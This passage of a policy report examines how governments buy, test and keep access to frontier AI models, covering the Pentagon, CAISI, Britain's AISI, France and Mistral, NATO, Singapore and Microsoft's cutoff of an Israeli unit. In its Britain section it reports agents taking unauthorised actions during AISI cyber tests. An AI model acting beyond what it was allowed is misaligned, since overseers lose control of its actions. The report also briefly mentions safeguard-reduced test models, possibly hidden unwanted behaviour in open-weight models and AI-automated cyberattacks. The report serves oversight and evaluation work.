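One official who spoke to Vincent won't let staff bring in a product they haven't run through AI at least once. Part of the purpose, the official said, is to "force that learning, because it's a different skill". This is a sensible way to get reluctant people to practise, but it could also produce a lot of perfunctory prompts, all of which would count towards the Pentagon's totals.

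### Building agents without programming access

DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by April 2026 staff had created about 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, which then had 1.2 million users, or one agent for every 12 users. The Department of War later reported "hundreds of thousands" of agents within the first six months. Some users may have made dozens of agents and abandoned most of them, and the Pentagon has not published how many are still in use.

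The Pentagon has also begun teaching its own personnel to build agents. The CDAO set up a GenAI.mil Task Force, and in July service members from the task force trained sailors in Hawaii to build agents. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes the task force as already streamlining work for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. The training is better evidence of lasting competence than a supplier-run seminar, because the instructors work for the Pentagon and can teach the same course after a supplier leaves.

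Yet in September the official who could do four hours' government work in 20 minutes at home told Vincent that the platform offered no API access and that agents could not be built there. The word "agent" may mean different things in the two accounts. On many platforms, a user can make a simple agent without programming, by writing instructions and attaching documents. An agent that reads incoming email, looks up a part number in a database and files an order needs access to all three systems, which the official lacked. Access may also have varied between offices.

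The Pentagon has good security reasons for those restrictions, since an agent with access to an inbox can leak or delete its contents, but they also limit what staff can learn. Programmers learn to build reliable tools by connecting a model to real data, watching it fail and fixing the fault. If the platform allows only self-contained assistants, which can't make those connections, its users mostly get better at writing instructions.

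### The civilian testers

The government's main civilian evaluator of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI has access to models that few people outside the labs see. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can find out, for example, how useful a model's help with a cyberattack would be, when the ordinary version may only refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings,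 with evaluators from other agencies taking part.

The office has the expertise to use this access. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. CAISI gained its expertise by hiring people who already knew how frontier models work, not through a purchase, and it gets the models through voluntary research agreements.

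CAISI has little money, however. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer estimates its funding this year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year federal loan. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

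CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence CAISI's findings, while others think it might bring CAISI more attention and money.

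The public can no longer see most of the results. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. US Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House that month to let publication continue where possible, arguing that the DeepSeek reports had helped developers avoid unsafe models. CAISI was still not publishing in November. Its staff haven't lost any skill, and other agencies can still benefit if CAISI shows them its findings. But outside researchers can't check unpublished methods for errors, and an agency without the right contacts may not learn that a test exists.

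Some of the testing is moving to the intelligence agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June, called for classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA has far more experience of cyber operations than NIST, so its testers may be better placed to judge what a model could do to a real network. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. If a lab declined, even highly skilled NSA testers would have no unreleased model from that lab to test.

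Two newer efforts could help agencies that want to run tests themselves. A NIST programme will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, which should keep labs from training on the tests (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, July 2026). Scale AI, which also sells AI to the Pentagon, has released DualChem, a set of tests to help agencies judge the risks of using a model in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, October 2026).

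The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by developers or by vendors they choose. That is an overstatement, given CAISI's evaluations, but it is closer to the truth for American tests with public results.

### Suppliers that test their own products

Military testing has been shrinking as the Pentagon buys more AI. *The Business of Military AI*, a report from the law and policy institute Brennan Center for Justice (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), finds that industry leaders have a growing role in buying, testing and overseeing technologies they have a financial stake in.

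Part of their evidence is that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office and ended all its contractor support. The office oversees 268 weapons systems, some of which rely heavily on AI. With fewer staff, it will find it harder to check whether the armed services and their vendors are testing those systems properly.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked vendors to fill in worksheets on matters such as how they evaluated performance and prevented tampering. In a 2022 review, the unit found that vendors tended to leave out sensitive information, or even basic details of how their algorithms worked. It concluded that the Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website in 2025.

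The Pentagon had Scale AI develop a framework for testing and evaluating language models, although Scale also supplies such models. Industry leaders have urged the department to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this with the American aviation regulator's decision to let Boeing oversee some of its own safety work, which experts believe contributed to two fatal crashes. Executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have become Army Reserve officers who advise on AI strategy. The Army says they take no part in its contracts, but their advice could still increase demand for what their companies sell.

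Some industry involvement is unavoidable, since a developer knows things about its model that no outsider can discover quickly. A framework written by a vendor may be good, but it is harmful if nobody in government can tell whether it is. Much of the Brennan Center's evidence concerns weapons and older kinds of AI, and the 2022 review predates the frontier contracts. The Pentagon does some testing of its own. Before its break with Anthropic, it and its cloud companies tested each new version of Claude on prompts that imitated real missions.

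A 2021 Air Force test illustrates what the government can lose. A target recognition system detected missile threats correctly only 25% of the time because the test footage was shot from a different angle than its training footage. The vendor's figures might never have revealed this if the vendor had tested only on familiar footage. In September 2025, an Army memo found "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system developed by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The Army could not control what users could see or do in it. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately, which suggests that it still had people who could find serious faults in a contractor's system and get them fixed.

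### Models the government makes for itself

Before GenAI.mil, the Pentagon had its own chatbots. The best known were the Air Force Research Laboratory's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. Mazol said that about 80,000 people were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, on "homebrew, bespoke models" from that laboratory and elsewhere. Michael gave the same number for December 2025, almost a year later, so it is presumably a rough figure.

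These projects' developers mainly put government software around existing open models. They had to build and adapt systems but not train a frontier model, so "homebrew" overstates what they did. The engineers still had to choose a model, find hardware for it and work out why it failed, and an agency would need those skills if a commercial supplier withdrew.

GenAI.mil reached about twenty times as many people as the older chatbots and gave them better models. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force made it their preferred platform, which left the older chatbots with little purpose. Few users would want to go back. But the move also gave the services less reason to pay their own engineers to run models, so buying may have reduced their ability to run models while teaching more staff to use them.

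The Department of Energy's national laboratories come closest to being able to train a large model. They have decades of experience running supercomputers and much data that no company has. Argonne National Laboratory has trained language models for science under the name AuroraGPT, though on a much smaller scale than the frontier labs. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directed the department to combine its laboratories' computers and data into a single platform for scientific AI. The plan includes training specialised models as well as using commercial ones. A month later the department announced agreements with 24 organisations to work on it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

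The Genesis Mission could produce models the government owns, and these might outperform a general-purpose model at tasks such as predicting how a material behaves under pressure. They would not replace Claude or ChatGPT, and the government did not intend them to. Los Alamos has its own supercomputer but still brought in OpenAI's o3 for general reasoning.

### How far the state is from one lab

The government has far more money than Anthropic but has put little of it into this kind of work. Anthropic's revenue in March 2026 was running at about $19 billion a year, enough to equal CAISI's $15 million budget in about seven hours. The Pentagon has a budget of $1 trillion and asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, according to Toh and Ayoub. That request, much of it for drones and other weapons, is almost 900 times CAISI's funding.

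The gap in computing power is harder to close. Anthropic arranged in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. El Capitan, the government's leading supercomputer, has more than 40,000 processors and draws about 30 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of that capacity. Those processors could train a sizeable model, but the government uses them to simulate nuclear weapons, and a long training run would displace that work.

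The government lacks the computing power even to run the models it buys. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares" him because "we don't have the capacity", according to Harper. He wants the department to choose models of the right size for each task. Doing that well requires evaluators to establish that a small model is good enough before an office gives up a large one.

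The national laboratories employ tens of thousands of scientists and engineers, more than any frontier lab has researchers, but very few of those employees have trained a frontier model. CAISI has some of the right specialists, but not many. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, its entire budget would pay for 60 people, with nothing left for computers. A single researcher's pay package at Meta can exceed that budget, though such packages usually cover several years.

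These gaps matter much more for training models than for evaluating them. CAISI has evaluated dozens of models with a tiny fraction of a lab's resources. With $100 million, it still couldn't train a rival to Claude, but it could test many more models, and more thoroughly.

### Whether buying builds capability

Supporters of the contracts think the government will learn from what it buys. They argue that staff will become skilled by using the systems, that this skill will help them judge the systems independently, and that independent judgement will give the government control.

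People who work with a model every day usually learn how to phrase a request and which answers to check, and the Pentagon has half a million regular users. But it has published no measurement of how much they have learned. It could measure this fairly cheaply by giving a few hundred users a summary with planted errors, counting how many they find, and repeating the test a year later. Without a test like that, officials can't rule out that automation bias is making users less careful as they get used to the model.

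The evidence doesn't show that staff who become skilled at using models also learn to judge them independently. An experienced user may know that a model is bad at citations, but to find out whether a new model is safer or better than its rivals, an agency also needs a representative set of tests, staff with time to run them, and managers who will accept a bad result. Using models more often doesn't provide any of these. The government's strongest evaluators are at CAISI, and they got their expertise from working in the field, some of them at the labs, before they joined.

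Wider government use of AI models may have made testing more necessary, but it did not reliably produce more testers. A defender of the contracts could argue that once a million people depend on a model, someone has to check it, and money for testing should follow. The NSA's benchmarks and NIST's new platform fit this prediction. But while GenAI.mil was growing, the operational testing office had half its former staff and Congress was still giving CAISI $10 million a year.

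Judgement can give a government some control, because officials who know that a new version is worse can refuse to install it. But they also need the authority to act on what they find. CAISI seems to have run tests days before the administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that presidential advisers and business leaders fought over the decision and that the tests seem to have had little influence on it. No agency or lab is legally required to follow CAISI's advice. An evaluator who finds a flaw also can't correct it without the model's weights and permission to change them, so the government would have to ask the lab for a fix or choose another model.

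The idea of absorptive capacity suggests a more modest version of the argument, that buying builds capability where an agency already employs people who can learn from the supplier. On that view, the government should hire evaluators before it signs the contracts, so that they can help write the terms and question the labs' engineers from the start. This would not cost much by the Pentagon's standards, since CAISI's budget for the year is less than 2% of the $800 million ceiling on the four awards.

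## How other governments have arranged access to frontier models

France's armed forces ministry hired specialists before it signed with a lab. It set up an AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024 under an engineer who had run generative AI projects at Google. Ten months later, AMIAD reached its first agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that trains language models. A ministry text in AASSDN's *Innovation* (2026) gives AMIAD a target of 300 recruits by the end of 2026 and describes a classified supercomputer that opened outside Paris in September 2025. Comparing France and other buyers with the United States can help show whether American agencies depend on their suppliers because they bought commercial AI or because of how they bought it.

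### France and Mistral

The March 2025 agreement provided for joint research on subjects such as robotics and models that run on military equipment, and for turning some of Mistral's technology into defence products. Its aim was to secure France's technological sovereignty, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025). A broader contract followed in December. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that it runs for three years and that its value is undisclosed.

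Marchandon (2026) reports in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the contract gives the armed forces and related bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, access to Mistral's models, software and services. Thierry (2026) writes in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* that the uses include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotics unit called Pendragon.

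Mistral said its products would run "on France's own infrastructure". If that means machines Mistral cannot access, the models would keep working after a dispute with the company, as o3 would at Los Alamos. Mistral also said it would fine-tune models on defence data, so the company does at least some of the adaptation. The public announcements don't make clear whether AMIAD's engineers may retrain the models themselves, or whether the ministry keeps the adapted weights after three years. But Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, and AMIAD can copy and retrain those regardless of the contract's terms.

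French ownership mainly changes who can interfere with the army's access. No foreign government can simply order Mistral to stop serving the French army, and if Mistral itself refused, it would face French courts and law. But France has no other lab like Mistral, so it has given up much of the competition that helped the Pentagon replace Claude. If Mistral fell behind or raised its prices, the ministry would have to accept that, use open-weight models from elsewhere, or buy from the American firms it had hoped to avoid.

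The ministry's stated goal is to control the dependencies it accepts (Ministère des Armées, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). In June 2026 it declared defence AI an "essential security interest", a status under European law that lets it bypass ordinary purchasing procedures. The minister, Catherine Vautrin, said some purchases would take weeks instead of months. The declaration defines defence AI as AI built into systems for using or suppressing force, so a chatbot that drafts contracts may not qualify.

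### Britain's early look at new models

Britain has sought early access to new models so that its experts can test them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed non-binding memoranda with three labs in 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) mostly concerns public services and research. The department later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government's website, starting with advice for job seekers.

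The OpenAI agreement deals more with infrastructure. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides say they may explore OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* describes a plan with Nvidia and the British company Nscale to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain. That would keep data in the country and put the machines under the jurisdiction of British courts, but OpenAI would still own the models and decide when to update them.

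Google made the clearest promise about testing. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company will give the AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's government testing body, "priority technical access" to its frontier models. British scientists also get priority access to some of the company's research tools. The memorandum lasts 36 months, commits no money from either side, and gives Google no advantage in bidding for contracts. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) adds that Google DeepMind will share data and ideas for joint research, including work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

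In return, the labs get expert testing that they don't pay for. In April 2026 AISI tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August AISI documented agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models taking unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, but found no harm outside the tests.

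AISI's access then became uncertain. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although it did give comparable American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no reason for the difference. The British government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release just a week earlier, which suggested that the missed test was a single decision by Anthropic.

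By 25 September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the American government had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its early access after all, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Still, the request had shown Britain that a third party could interrupt its arrangement with the labs.

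Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on labs' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. The European Union has gone some way towards this. Its AI Act lets the EU's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Britain could pass a similar law, and Narayan has not ruled one out. But a lab could respond by releasing its models later in Britain, or not at all, and a British law could not oblige the US government to let an American company hand over an unreleased model.

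AISI would keep its skills if it lost early access. Its staff could run the same network attack on a model after release, though their warnings would come later. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so AISI could need the company's permission to use it even after launch.

### NATO's air-gapped system

NATO has bought a system similar to what parts of the American government already use. Google Cloud (2025) announced in November a multi-million-dollar contract to supply its air-gapped system for classified work at a NATO centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, which studies lessons from Russia's war against Ukraine. Breaking Defense reported that the air-gapped product includes Gemini and machine translation, though not necessarily everything Google sells on its ordinary cloud.

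As in the American installations, Google cannot switch off NATO's air-gapped cloud remotely. The Stack's *Google follows MOD deal with air-gapped NATO cloud win* calls it a managed service, so NATO's staff will probably get little practice running models. Britain's defence ministry had signed a similar contract with Google ten weeks earlier, which suggests allied buyers find the arrangement attractive.

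Nothing in the announcement indicates that NATO will get a copy of Gemini that it could move to other machines or retrain. NATO is in a similar position to an American agency with the same product, except that an American export order could stop Google from supplying NATO with updates.

### A national model built on someone else's

According to RUSI, Singapore's national programme, which produces the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages, builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of training a model from scratch. Singapore can run, inspect and alter the adapted models, and its engineers learn how to adapt and test models through this work. The government pays for the engineers' time and the computers.

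Because SEA-LION is built on Qwen, it should reason about as well as the version it uses and handle regional languages better. It is probably further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models are, because Singapore can start work only after Alibaba publishes, and may choose a smaller version that costs less to run. The regional training might matter more than this lag for a task such as summarising a complaint in Malay, but probably not for finding flaws in software.

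Building on Qwen also replaces one foreign dependence with another, milder one. Alibaba can't take back weights that Singapore has downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones. Singapore's engineers also can't be sure that the original training left no unwanted behaviour in the model.

A group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans in 2026 for what they called Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Training a model from scratch would avoid inheriting behaviour from an existing model, but it would cost far more, and the announcement does not show that the result will match the American labs' models.

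| Arrangement | Access | Possession | Control | Competence | What the government gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Mistral | Mistral's models, for three years | Certain for the models Mistral publishes, undisclosed for the rest | Over hosting and data; retraining rights undisclosed | AMIAD's own engineers, plus joint research | Payment, and defence data for fine-tuning |
| Britain's memoranda | Early testing, while the labs and Washington allow it | None | None | Strong in evaluation | Test findings, research help and possible support for data centres |
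| NATO and Google | AI tools on an isolated system | No known usable copy of Gemini | Over data and who may use the system | Mostly in use | A multi-million-dollar payment |
| Singapore's national model | As much as its computers allow | Full | Over its own version, but not over the next Qwen | In adapting and testing models | Public money for staff and computing |

These differences show that what a government gets depends a good deal on its own choices. France insisted on using its own machines, and Britain built a strong testing institute without buying a model. But none of the four is known to have a top American model that it may freely copy and retrain, and the Pentagon does not have one either. The leading labs have little reason to sell such rights while customers keep accepting less. Singapore has these rights to its own model because it started from one that anyone can download.

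### When the supplier answers to another state

An American agency can lose access to a model if the supplier withdraws or if the agency's own government bans the supplier. A foreign agency can lose access for either reason, or because the supplier's government orders the supplier to cut it off.

On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Fable 5 had been out for three days. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at a summit soon afterwards, but RUSI says they did not discuss the order. The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

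American customers also lost the models, but their own government had made the decision and could reverse it, while foreign governments that had no part in the dispute could only ask for a reversal. Anthropic complied with the June order at once. Microsoft, by contrast, has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. That promise is worth having, but a ministry could still be without its model for weeks while the judges decided.

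### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A foreign military customer can also lose a service because the supplier objects to how the customer uses it. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone call recordings from the mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft opened a formal review, noting that its standard terms forbid such use (Microsoft, 2025).

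On 25 September, 50 days after the earlier article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of its services to the Israeli defense unit (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the decision covered specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Smith presented the withdrawal as a company's ordinary choice about what to sell and mentioned no request from the American government.

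Microsoft's reviewers used the company's own business records and did not read the unit's files. The records showed that the Israeli ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources knew things Microsoft could not see. A supplier that respects its customer's privacy may therefore learn of a forbidden use only from press reports, which in this case also warned the customer.

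The unit appears to have used that warning to move its recordings. BHRRC's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian's finding that the unit appeared to have moved them out of the country within days of the first story. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so the move to Amazon is unconfirmed.

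If the unit had already moved the recordings, Microsoft's decision did it much less harm than it would have on the day the article was published. Recordings are also easy to move, because they work on any company's storage. An AI service is harder to replace, as the Pentagon found with Claude, and a model fine-tuned on Microsoft's cloud might have been impossible to move. Microsoft did not name the AI services it disabled, so outsiders can't tell how much difficulty the unit had replacing them.

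Israel also had less power to retaliate than the United States would have had. Israel could stop buying from Microsoft, but few of Microsoft's other customers would follow, whereas American defence contractors dropped Claude after the Pentagon's ban. People who argue that a state's legal power matters more than its contracts are usually thinking of the United States. Their argument is weaker for a smaller state that buys from abroad.

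### A weaker model to keep or a stronger one to rent

Whether a government should accept a weaker model that it can keep depends on how much weaker the model is and when the government might lose access to a rented one. As an invented example, suppose a ministry plans for 60 months, including two months of crisis when a model is worth ten times as much as usual. In an ordinary month, a rented model does 100 units of useful work and a model the ministry holds does 80.

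Over the whole period, the rented model provides 7,800 units if uninterrupted and 5,800 if it is cut off during the crisis. The held model provides 6,240 either way. Renting is therefore better unless the chance of a cut-off is above 78%. If the held model does 95 units a month instead of 80, that threshold falls to about 20%. A good open-weight model translates documents and summarises reports nearly as well as the rented one, so a ministry that mostly does this work has reason to hold its own model even if it thinks a cut-off is fairly unlikely.

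The gap can be much wider in cyber operations, because a model that is slightly worse at reasoning may miss the one flaw that matters. RUSI says that some open-weight models have come close to the frontier on cyber tests, but that closed models are still better at the hardest parts of exploiting flaws. It also says that the operators' skill and the software around a model matter a great deal. In late 2025, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A state with skilled operators can therefore make up some of the difference, which is an argument for spending on people before a national model.

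A ministry can also rent the stronger model and keep the held one as a backup. In the example, this provides 7,400 units even if access to the rented model is cut off and the ministry has to switch during the crisis, which is more than the held model alone could provide. The ministry would have to pay to keep the backup ready for use.

France is trying to make that kind of switch easier. Its arms procurement agency has begun a broad review of its contract clauses, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). The agency wants to force suppliers to build open systems so that the ministry can add AI from start-ups or AMIAD.
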